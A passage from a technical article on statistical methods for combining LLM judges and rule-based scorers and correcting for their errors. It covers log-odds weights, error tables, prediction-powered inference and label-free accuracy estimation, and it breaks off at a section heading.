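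If a scorer is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, with accuracy *p*, its two weights are plus and minus log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this formula to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the best way to weight independent voters whose accuracy is known. The naive Bayes classifier uses the same calculation.

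In the earlier example of one scorer that is right 95% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, the weights are 2.94, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weak scorers can't outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote is right 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a majority vote. When all the scorers are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a majority vote is then optimal. The same paper's formula extends to a choice among *K* answers, where the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)) if errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. A scorer that picks the right one of four answers only 40% of the time still gets a positive weight, 0.69.

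### Different weights for pass and fail

A pass from the keyword check moves the log-odds more than four times as far as a fail, while a fail from the LLM judge is stronger evidence than a pass. Weights based only on each scorer's overall accuracy ignore these differences. When half the outputs are good, the check is right 76.5% of the time and the judge 80%, so the accuracy formula gives weights of ±1.18 and ±1.39. The combined score would then follow the judge whenever the two disagree. An output that the check passes and the judge fails would get a 45% probability of being good, instead of the 80% given by separate weights for passes and fails.

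Many aggregation models nevertheless use one accuracy per scorer. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) proves that under its model, a common type for combining labelling rules, each rule must have the same accuracy on both classes when it votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) also estimates one accuracy per judge.

This does little harm when scorers compare two answers in random order, as in Li's study and in PAJAMA. A program that scores each answer separately must then be equally accurate whether the first or the second answer is better, because random ordering makes the two cases interchangeable. This symmetry doesn't hold for an LLM judge that favours whichever answer comes first, or for pass/fail scorers.

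*Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi, 2019) replaced Snorkel's single parameter per rule with a separate one for each class. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.41 to 0.48, from 0.66 to 0.69 and from 0.70 to 0.81 on three datasets, and stayed the same on two others. Both models had to estimate their parameters without labels, so the gains may partly come from the per-class parameters being easier to estimate.

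Separate weights depend heavily on rare errors. A pass from the check is strong evidence because the check passes only 2% of bad outputs. If the true figure were 4%, the likelihood ratio would halve and the 80% in the example would drop to 66%. Changing the sensitivity by the same two points, from 0.55 to 0.53, would lower the 80% only to 79%.

The rule also automatically reverses the verdicts of a scorer that is worse than chance. If its sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, a pass has a negative weight and a fail has a positive one.

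### When good outputs are rare

If only one output in ten is good, the prior odds are 1/9 and the prior log-odds are −2.20. The weights stay the same.

| Keyword check | LLM judge | Probability good, prior 0.5 | Probability good, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 99% | 90% |
| Pass | Fail | 80% | 30% |
| Fail | Pass | 58% | 13% |
| Fail | Fail | 6% | 0.7% |

When the prior probability that an output is good is 0.5, a pass from either scorer is enough to make the output more likely good than bad, but when the prior is 0.1, both scorers must pass it. A fixed voting rule can therefore be correct for only one of these two priors.

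Combining the scores improves accuracy modestly. Accepting only the outputs that are more than 50% likely to be good gives the right decision 82% of the time when half of all outputs are good, compared with 80% for the judge alone. When one in ten is good, it gives the right decision 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the check alone. The probabilities are arguably more useful than the extra accuracy, because they distinguish an accepted output that is 99% likely to be good from one that is 58% likely.

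A wrong prior shifts every output's log-odds by the same amount, so it matters mainly when there is a pass mark or when the evaluator wants to estimate what share of a model's outputs is good. If an evaluator uses a strong model's prior for a weak one, the weak model's outputs will look better than they are.

### Abstentions

If a scorer abstains equally often on good and bad outputs, an abstention has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, so it doesn't change the combined score. In the example, if the keyword check abstains and the prior is 0.5, the probability that the output is good is 75% after a pass from the judge and 12.5% after a fail. *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) makes this assumption by giving each rule a single accuracy and a single voting rate. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves the same result for human labellers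 who skip some tasks, because the chance of skipping appears in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels.

Li skips a verdict in this way when the software cannot extract it from an LLM judge's reply. This is safe only if extraction fails equally often for both possible answers.

When the rates differ, the abstention is evidence and needs its own weight:

log( share of good outputs on which the scorer abstains / share of bad outputs on which it abstains ).

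Suppose an answer checker crashes on 10% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, because bad answers are more often garbled. A crash then has a weight of log(0.1 / 0.4), or −1.39. The crash rates also change the weights of the checker's votes. Suppose that when it reaches a verdict, it passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Since it reaches a verdict on 90% of good outputs and only 60% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.2), or 6.75. Ignoring the crashes would give 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5.

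Rules that can vote in only one direction are easy to mishandle. A programmer might write the keyword check to vote "good" when it finds a keyword and to abstain when it doesn't. Suppose the judge passes an output and the check abstains. Ignoring the abstention would give a 75% probability that the output is good, when the correct figure is 58%.

A related problem, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, is that Snorkel's single parameter forces a one-directional rule's abstention rates on the two classes to add up to 100%. The keyword check finds nothing in 45% of good outputs, so the model would have to set the rate for bad outputs at 55%, although the true rate is 98%.

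An abstention can also show that an item is a close call without favouring either side. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) studies labellers who are more likely to abstain the closer an item is to the boundary between two classes. PAJAMA's abstentions are similar in that each suggests the two answers are close by that program's measure. When the order is random, an abstention doesn't indicate which answer is better, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of *d* but not its size. If the other scorers are less accurate on close pairs, a model with fixed error rates will be too confident about those pairs.

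### Numeric scores

When true quality is a number, the counterpart of sensitivity and specificity is the straight-line model from the audit:

score = *a* + *b* × quality + noise.

Subtracting the offset *a* from the score and dividing the result by the slope *b* gives an estimate of quality. If the score's noise has standard deviation σ, the estimate's noise has standard deviation σ/*b*. The best weight for each estimate is one over its variance, or *b*²/σ². Statisticians call this weight the estimate's *precision*, which is unrelated to the precision of a pass/fail scorer.

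| | Readability program | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offset *a* | 4 | 2 |
| Slope *b* | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise in the score σ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Score for this output | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Estimate of quality | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Noise in the estimate | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight | 0.0625 | 1 |

The weighted average is (0.0625 × 8 + 1 × 6) / 1.0625, or 6.1. Averaging the two estimates equally would give 7.0, which puts too much weight on the program's estimate, since dividing by a small slope magnified its noise. Min-max scaling has the same weakness because it stretches the readability scores to the same range as the judge's and then treats the two as equally informative.

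The prior counts as one more estimate. If outputs have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the prior has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.25, which lowers the combined score to 5.9.

Each scorer adds its estimate times its weight, or *b*(score − *a*)/σ², to the numerator. A scorer with a slope near zero has almost no effect, and a higher score from one with a negative slope lowers the combined estimate, so the formula handles scorers that run in opposite directions without a separate step. The purely numeric version of *CARE*, the model with explicit terms for shared biases, also estimates quality as a weighted sum of scores, but Zhao and colleagues obtain the weights without labels.

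### Numeric scores beside yes-or-no flags

A numeric score can also enter the log-odds rule. The scorer needs a typical distribution of scores for good outputs and another for bad ones, and the likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the observed score divided by the height of the second. If both are bell curves with standard deviation σ and means *m*₁ (good) and *m*₀ (bad), the weight is

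( (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / σ² ) × ( score − (*m*₁ + *m*₀)/2 ).

Suppose an LLM judge's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 for good outputs and 5 for bad ones, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Each score changes the log-odds that an output is good by half its difference from 6, so a 9 adds 1.5 and a 3 subtracts 1.5. We add the keyword check's weight to this. With a prior of 0.5, a 3 from the judge and a pass from the check give log-odds of 1.81, or a probability of 86%. *CARE* uses the same kind of bell curves when quality is either good or bad, but their means also depend on whether a confounder is present.

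Turning the judge's scores into passes and fails at a cutoff of 6 would lose information. Every score above 6 would get a weight of 0.81, whereas the correct weights are 1.5 for a 9 and 0.05 for a 6.1. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured this loss with logistic regression, a method that learns weights from labelled examples. On five benchmarks, numeric scores gave results 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points better than pass/fail versions of the same scores. With few labels, however, simple cutoffs did about as well and were more robust, and the paper's main method uses them.

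Bell curves fit poorly when many scores sit near the ends of a fixed range. For scores between 0 and 1, Chatterjee and colleagues use beta distributions, which can peak near either end, and multiply them by the terms for yes-or-no rules. One of their rules detects married couples by looking for words such as "married" near two names. The numeric version measures how close the nearby words are in meaning, so it also responds to "wed". Adding numeric versions raised F1 on three datasets (from 0.50 to 0.58, from 0.45 to 0.54 and from 0.82 to 0.97) and made no difference on a fourth.

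If quality is a number, a yes-or-no flag needs a pass rate at each level of quality instead of one sensitivity and one specificity. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, all five levels are equally common, and an unbiased judge with a noise of 1 scores an output at 3.5. The second row of the table uses the bell curve to show how well each level fits that score. If the flag passes the output, we multiply each entry by the flag's pass rate at that level.

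| Quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the judge's score | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Flag's pass rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Dividing the products by their total turns them into probabilities, and the average quality is then 3.9. If the flag fails the output instead, the same calculation with the fail rates gives 3.1. The judge's score alone gives 3.5. Measuring five pass rates takes more labels than measuring two error rates, but a smooth curve with two parameters can replace the five rates when labels are scarce.

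## Estimating error rates with human labels

Human labels on a small sample of outputs can help score individual outputs, for example to decide which answers to keep as training data. They can also help estimate an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. These goals need different methods, because good guesses about individual outputs can still produce a wrong average.

The LLM judge from the previous section has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the outputs are good, the best guess about any one output is the judge's verdict, which is right 80% of the time. However, the judge wrongly passes 15% of all outputs and wrongly fails only 5%, so its pass rate is 60%, ten points above the true rate.

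### Error tables

The simplest way to score outputs starts by counting each scorer's errors on a *calibration set*, a small set of outputs with trusted labels. An *error table* lists how often a scorer gives each verdict on good outputs and on bad ones. The log-odds rule from the previous section then uses these tables to turn the verdicts on a new output into a probability that it is good. If the calibration set is a random sample, its share of good outputs can serve as the prior.

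In a small sample, a count of zero can make a scorer look infallible. Suppose an auditor labels 25 good outputs and 25 bad ones, and a keyword check passes 14 of the good and none of the bad. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.56 divided by zero, so one pass would make an output certainly good, whatever the other scorers returned. *Add-one smoothing* prevents this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group. The pass rates become 15/27 and 1/27, and the likelihood ratio is 15. Another common choice is to add half a pass and half a fail, which gives a ratio of 29. With an even prior, a pass then means a 94% or a 97% chance that the output is good, and 50 labels are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

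Using a separate error table for each scorer assumes conditional independence. A *joint error table* avoids this assumption by counting each combination of verdicts for good and bad outputs. Suppose two checks each pass 80 of 100 good outputs and 20 of 100 bad ones. When both checks pass an output, separate tables give a likelihood ratio of 16 and, with an even prior, a 94% probability that the output is good. If both checks pass 70 of the good outputs and 15 of the bad ones, the correct ratio is 4.7 and the probability is 82%.

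Joint tables suit two or three scorers because they grow quickly with each one added, and ten pass/fail scorers already have 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro et al., 2026) uses a joint table to evaluate systems that search for documents before answering a question. An LLM judge gives one verdict on whether the search found the necessary information and another on whether the answer is correct. The table has 18 free numbers, three for each of six possible true situations, because the probabilities of the four verdict combinations in each situation must sum to one. Preliminary analyses did not support the simpler assumption that the two verdicts are independent. *The RAT* smooths the table with a Dirichlet prior, which extends add-one smoothing to more than two categories.

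### Training a model on the scores

The alternative is to train a model that takes all the scores as inputs and predicts the human label. It never needs an explicit error table. If 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-odds rule for the keyword check and LLM judge in the previous section becomes

log-odds = −2.72 + 4.09 × (keyword check) + 3.04 × (LLM judge).

Logistic regression fits an equation of this form, but it chooses all the numbers together to predict the labels as well as possible. This matters when scorers overlap, for example if someone adds an exact copy of the LLM judge. Separate error tables would count the judge's verdict twice, for a total weight of 6.09, while logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would give each copy about half of the original weight of 3.04.

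For numeric scores, the equation's constant term corrects for offsets, and the weights correct for compressed or stretched scales. A word count can get a negative weight if the other scorers favour long answers. Some patterns need an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of one input depend on another. For example, a check that is reliable only on short answers needs a term that multiplies its verdict by an indicator for short answers. Decision trees and neural networks can learn interactions without explicit terms, but they need many more labels.

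A trained model's constant also reflects the share of good outputs in the calibration set. If half of that set was good but only one in ten new outputs is, every probability will be too high. The two priors differ by 2.20 in log-odds, so subtracting 2.20 from the constant corrects this if nothing else about the outputs has changed. With error tables, the prior is a separate number, so it is easier to replace.

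### AutoMetrics

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system for new tasks with fewer than 100 human labels. A language model first writes task-specific criteria and turns them into LLM judges, 17 by default. A search step then picks 30 candidates from these judges and a bank of 48 existing metrics, which range from edit distance and a readability formula to reward models with up to 70 billion parameters.

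Thirty candidates are too many for ordinary regression on so few labels, especially as many of them measure similar things. The system uses *partial least squares* instead. It rescales every metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then looks for the weights **w** (with squares that sum to 1) that maximise

cov(**Xw**, *y*)²,

where **X** holds the metric scores and *y* the human labels. With a single set of weights, as here, the solution is simple: each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the labels. Three metrics with correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 get weights of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. A straight line then converts the weighted sum into a predicted label.

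The system runs this procedure twice, first on all 30 candidates and then on the five with the largest weights. It then drops any generated LLM judge with a negative weight, because a higher score from a generated judge should mean better quality. It keeps existing metrics with negative weights, since a metric such as length can reasonably count against conciseness.

These weights are fairly stable because each depends on only one correlation. For the same reason, the method ignores overlap between metrics, so two copies of the same metric both get full weight. It also can't use a scorer that measures only a bias, such as the earlier program that flagged long answers. If length is unrelated to quality in the calibration set, partial least squares gives that program a weight of zero.

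Ryan and colleagues tested the system on five tasks and measured the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With Qwen3-32B as the judging model, the system had the highest correlation on every task, from 0.15 for code suggestions to 0.38 for product descriptions. The largest gain over the best alternative was on product descriptions, where a plain LLM judge reached 0.27, but the margins of error overlap. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation on travel plans, which had only 37 training labels, was −0.03, no better than chance.

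They also compared the two kinds of metric on validation data:

| Task | Existing metrics only | Generated LLM judges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Product descriptions (57 labels) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Code suggestions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans (37 labels) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

On the two smallest training sets, adding the existing metrics to the generated judges made the results worse, probably because some weak metrics correlate with the labels by chance when there are so few. In a separate test on three tasks with 5 to 640 labels, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. The system therefore uses only generated judges when it has fewer than 80 labels.

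This comparison does not isolate the effect of rule-based scorers, because the existing metrics include large reward models. In the fitted models that Ryan and colleagues show for chatbot answers and code, the only existing metrics among the final five are reward models. For product descriptions and travel plans, all five are generated LLM judges. The study is therefore good evidence that weights can be learned from few labels, but weak evidence that rule-based scorers add anything.

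### A learned combination of ten LLM judges

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used more labels but no rule-based scorers. Ten LLM judges each scored answers on one criterion, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. The data were 2,000 prompts with answers, 80% of which were used for training. For each answer, a language model simulated the "human" rating by playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

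The study tested two learned aggregators. A *generalised additive model* fits a smooth curve to each judge's scores and adds up the results. It can learn, for example, that the step from 1 to 2 on clarity matters more than the step from 3 to 4, but it doesn't model interactions between judges. A small neural network can learn both curves and interactions. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the ratings that each method explains.

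| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Linear regression accounted for more than half of the gain over the plain average. Allowing curves added another 0.03, and the neural network's interactions added almost nothing. Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scales, for example by making the judges too harsh or too generous. R² fell by up to 40% for the plain average but stayed fairly stable for the learned aggregators, which can undo such distortions. Since language models supplied both the scores and the ratings, both may share biases that real people do not have.

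### What 50, 500 and 5,000 labels can support

With about 50 labels, each error rate is estimated from perhaps 25 outputs. Smoothed error tables for two or three scorers are reasonable with this little data, as are weights based on single correlations, which AutoMetrics uses. Flexible models are risky. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, boosted decision trees fitted to a fixed set of existing metrics ranked outputs worse than chance, with correlations of −0.21 on product descriptions and −0.12 on travel plans.

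Around 500 labels are enough for logistic or linear regression on roughly ten scorers, with a penalty on large weights. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten labels of the rarer kind per weight. But if only one output in ten is good, 500 labels include only about 50 good outputs, enough for about five weights. 500 labels would also be enough for joint error tables for two or three scorers.

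With about 5,000 labels, it becomes practical to fit curves, interactions and separate error rates for different topics or lengths. The extra accuracy may still be small. Sprejer and colleagues trained on 1,600 examples, and their best aggregator beat linear regression by only 0.034.

### Correcting an average

A scorer's observed pass rate has two parts, the good outputs that it correctly passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

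observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a true rate of 0.50, the observed rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50, as it should be. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to LLM judges.

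This judge overstates true pass rates below 0.75 and understates those above it, so the direction of the bias depends on the model under test. A model with a true rate of 0.90 has an observed rate of 0.84, which shrinks the gap between it and the 0.50 model from 40 points to 24. Uncorrected pass rates therefore make models look more alike than they are.

Averaging the probabilities from an item-level model is not a safe substitute for the correction. With a prior of 0.5, a pass from this judge means a 75% chance that the output is good, and a fail means 12.5%. If the model under test is right only 10% of the time, the judge passes 36% of its outputs and the average probability is 35%, whereas the correction gives (0.36 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.10.

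A small denominator magnifies errors in the observed rate. The denominator here is 0.6, so any such error grows by a factor of 1.7. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1 and the factor is 10. If half of the outputs are good, this judge passes 55% of them. Overestimating its specificity by 0.03 raises the corrected rate from 0.50 to 0.62, and underestimating it by 0.03 lowers the corrected rate to 0.29. When sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the scorer passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality.

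The calibration set adds uncertainty even when the scorer has judged an unlimited number of outputs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate over *n* outputs, θ is the true rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good outputs. More verdicts shrink only the first term. With θ = 0.5, 100 labelled outputs of each kind and an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge in the example, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Ignoring the judge and simply averaging the 200 human labels would give a margin of 7 points.

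This result is common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than checking answers directly for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct check. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, calibration took about 30% fewer.

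### Prediction-powered inference

If the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs, the share of good outputs in it already estimates the true rate, but the correction above doesn't use that estimate.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does. It starts from the scorer's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the average amount by which the scorer overstates quality on the labelled ones:

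estimate = pass rate on unlabelled outputs − average of (verdict − human label) on labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge passes 6,000 of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. People label another 200 and find 96 good. The judge passes 86 of those 96 and 32 of the 104 bad ones, or 118 in total. It overstates the share of good outputs by 22 in 200, or 11 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 60% − 11% = 49% good.

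A tuned version, PPI++, can rely on the scorer less. It starts from the human labels and adjusts for how the labelled sample differs from the rest:

estimate = share good in labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the scorer. The best value here is about 0.61, because outputs that pass the scorer are roughly 60 percentage points, not 100, more likely to be good than outputs that fail.

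*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. The table shows the methods applied to the example, with margins calculated from the paper's variance formulas for a true rate of 50%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 48.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 49.7% | ±9.1 points |
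| PPI | 49.0% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 48.6% | ±5.5 points |

Averaging the first two rows, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, also gives the last row. With PPI++, the 200 labels are as informative as 316 would be without a judge.

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the sensitivity-and-specificity correction is less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no method of this kind beats a well-tuned PPI++. In simulations with 20 to 200 labels, intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge's error rates were both 40%, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

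They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Claude Opus 4 was compared with three other models, 414 to 494 times each, and 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the correction. The usual formula gives widths of 0.23 to 0.26 from the labelled votes alone, so the judges, which were not much better than chance, probably added nothing. Trusting the judges without any correction was worse, because in three of the six tests the intervals never contained the true win rate.

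### When to use which correction

PPI needs labels on the same kind of outputs it evaluates. Suppose a team calibrates the judge in the example on a model with a true rate of 50%, where the judge overstates quality by 10 points. The team then tests a new model with a true rate of 10%, and the judge passes 36% of the new model's outputs. PPI subtracts the old 10 points and gives 26%, while the correction by sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. The correction still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, which the audits described earlier give reason to doubt. Fresh labels with PPI++ are better when a team can collect them.

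All of these formulas also work for rule-based scorers, and even a crude one can be useful. The keyword check from the previous section has a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.98. When half of all outputs are good and there are plenty of unlabelled ones, PPI++ with this check reduces the variance of the estimated pass rate by 34%. The LLM judge reduces it by 37.5% but costs far more.

Combining the two scorers does better still. For numeric scores, Chen and colleagues recommend predicting the human label from the score, averaging the predictions over all outputs, and then adding the average difference between the human label and the prediction on the labelled outputs. The same steps work with an aggregation model's prediction from several scorers. If the check and the judge err independently, using their combined probability reduces the variance by 54%, so 200 labels give the same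 precision as about 435 labels alone. The correction should use different labels from those used to train the model, because a model's errors on its own training data are too small.

Automatic scores can also guide which outputs to label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and took a random sample from each group. When they divided 200 labels among the groups in proportion to size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups. The confidence scores were badly calibrated, but this does not bias the estimate, since they only define the groups.

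### Many judges and many models

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied the equation for the observed pass rate to many judges and models at once. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged each piece as valid or invalid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. At those rates, the observed difference between two models' pass rates is about a fifth of the true difference.

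Each of the 196 pairs of judge and model has an observed pass rate. The 42 unknowns are the share of each model's feedback that is valid and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. An optimiser searches for the values that best reproduce the 196 rates, with a penalty for sensitivities and specificities that differ from the estimates based on human labels. The penalty is ten times as heavy for specificity as for sensitivity. The method assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model's feedback.

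With human labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points, against a maximum error of 14.8 points for majority vote. The design exaggerates this difference. The estimate required labels for about 5,000 pieces of feedback, and its error of 1.2 is an average over six tests, each leaving out a different model, whereas 14.8 is the worst of six errors. Majority vote also did worse because 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, mostly because of formatting faults. After Jain and colleagues repaired many of these, its worst error fell to 4.8 points. A rule that rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 judges reject it had a worst error of 2.8 points, although choosing the number four also required human labels.

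The six labelled models were also similar, with five giving valid feedback between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time. Estimating each left-out model's rate as the average of the other five, without any judges, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression halves that error, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than the one over majority vote. With labels for only one model, the regression only matched the four-vote rule, and with no labels its maximum error was 15.8 points.

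### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. If people make mistakes, the error tables describe how well a scorer agrees with people, which is not quite the same as how well it measures quality.

Suppose people mislabel 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, half of the outputs are good, and the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7. If the judge's errors are independent of people's, its sensitivity and specificity measured against their labels are 0.87 and 0.67. Labelling mistakes also distort the pass rate. In the earlier audit example, with the same 5% error rates, 10% of outputs were good but people labelled 14% as good. Choi and colleagues show that the correction for scorers also works for people, which here gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10. They give similar formulas for recovering the judge's true error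 rates, again assuming that its errors are independent of people's.

This independence assumption can easily fail. If a confident but wrong answer fools both the labeller and the LLM judge, the judge's pass counts as correct and the judge looks better than it is. A unit test is less likely to make the same mistake as a person reading the code, so independence is more plausible for some rule-based scorers.

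Correcting for labelling errors requires knowing how often they occur, which can't be estimated from a single label per output. The best method is to have experts carefully recheck a sample. A cheaper one is to have two people label the same outputs separately. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of outputs, so an agreement rate near 90% suggests an accuracy near 95%. Taking the majority label from three people cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7%, at three times the cost. These figures are optimistic because shared misunderstandings of the instructions raise agreement without raising accuracy.

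Random rating errors harm a trained model less than systematic ones, because they partly average out. Sprejer and colleagues replaced some of their simulated raters with faulty ones. When 30% of the raters made random errors of up to 3 points on a ten-point scale, R² stayed above 0.50. When half of the raters avoided the ends of the scale, R² fell below 0.40. A model trained on lenient ratings will learn to be lenient, and collecting more labels from the same people won't reveal the problem.

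Some disagreement between raters reflects different preferences rather than error. When Sprejer and colleagues trained and tested on the average rating of all 14 characters instead of the rating of one character chosen at random, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695. A child and a professor can reasonably want different answers, so the evaluator has to decide whose judgement the score should predict before collecting labels.

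## Estimating error rates without human labels

How often scorers agree is evidence of how accurate they are, even when nobody has labelled the outputs. Two scorers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of outputs, while two that guess at random agree on about half. Unlabelled outputs are plentiful, so agreement rates are easy to measure precisely, at least when the scorers are programs. But scorers can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

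### Three scorers

A scorer's verdict and the true label are each +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Their product is +1 when the scorer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product, *a*, is twice the scorer's accuracy minus one, so it is 0.8 for a scorer that is right 90% of the time and 0 for one that is right half the time.

Without labels, *a* cannot be calculated directly, but the product of two scorers' verdicts can be observed. It is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their errors are conditionally independent, the average of this product is one scorer's *a* times the other's.

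Suppose half of the outputs are good and scorers A, B and C have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. Their values of *a* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Pair | Share of outputs on which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.12 |

Someone who knows only these three products can recover the accuracies. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's value:

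- A: √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%
- B: √(0.48 × 0.12 / 0.16) = 0.6, an accuracy of 80%
- C: √(0.16 × 0.12 / 0.48) = 0.2, an accuracy of 60%

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents FlyingSquid, a system built on this formula. With more than three scorers, each scorer belongs to several groups of three, and the system takes the mean or median of the resulting estimates. Using one randomly chosen group per scorer instead made the results 23.8 points worse on average. The formula assumes that each scorer is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If that holds, the share of good outputs does not affect the estimates.

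Weak scorers make the estimates unstable because their products are small and appear in the denominator. With 1,000 outputs, the typical error in an average product is about 0.03. If the product for B and C were estimated at 0.09 instead of 0.12, A's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 96%. If C were right only 52% of the time, the true product for B and C would be 0.024, which is smaller than this typical error.

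### When two of the scorers share a bias

Now suppose B and C both favour long answers. Their accuracies stay the same, but they agree on 62% of outputs instead of 56%, so their average product rises from 0.12 to 0.24. The other two products don't change.

| Scorer | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 92% |
| C | 60% | 64% |

The best scorer falls to second place because the method counts six extra points of agreement between the other two as evidence of accuracy. The mistake cannot be detected from the three products, since three scorers with accuracies of 78%, 92% and 64% and independent errors would produce exactly the same values.

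The errors in the estimated accuracies also make the combined verdict less accurate. With the true accuracies, the log-odds weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so A outweighs the other two together and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. With the estimated accuracies, the weights are 1.28, 2.50 and 0.58, so B outweighs the other two and the vote is right only 80% of the time. Equal weights can therefore be better than badly estimated ones, since a plain majority vote would be right 85% of the time if A's errors are still independent of the other two.

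### Unequal error rates

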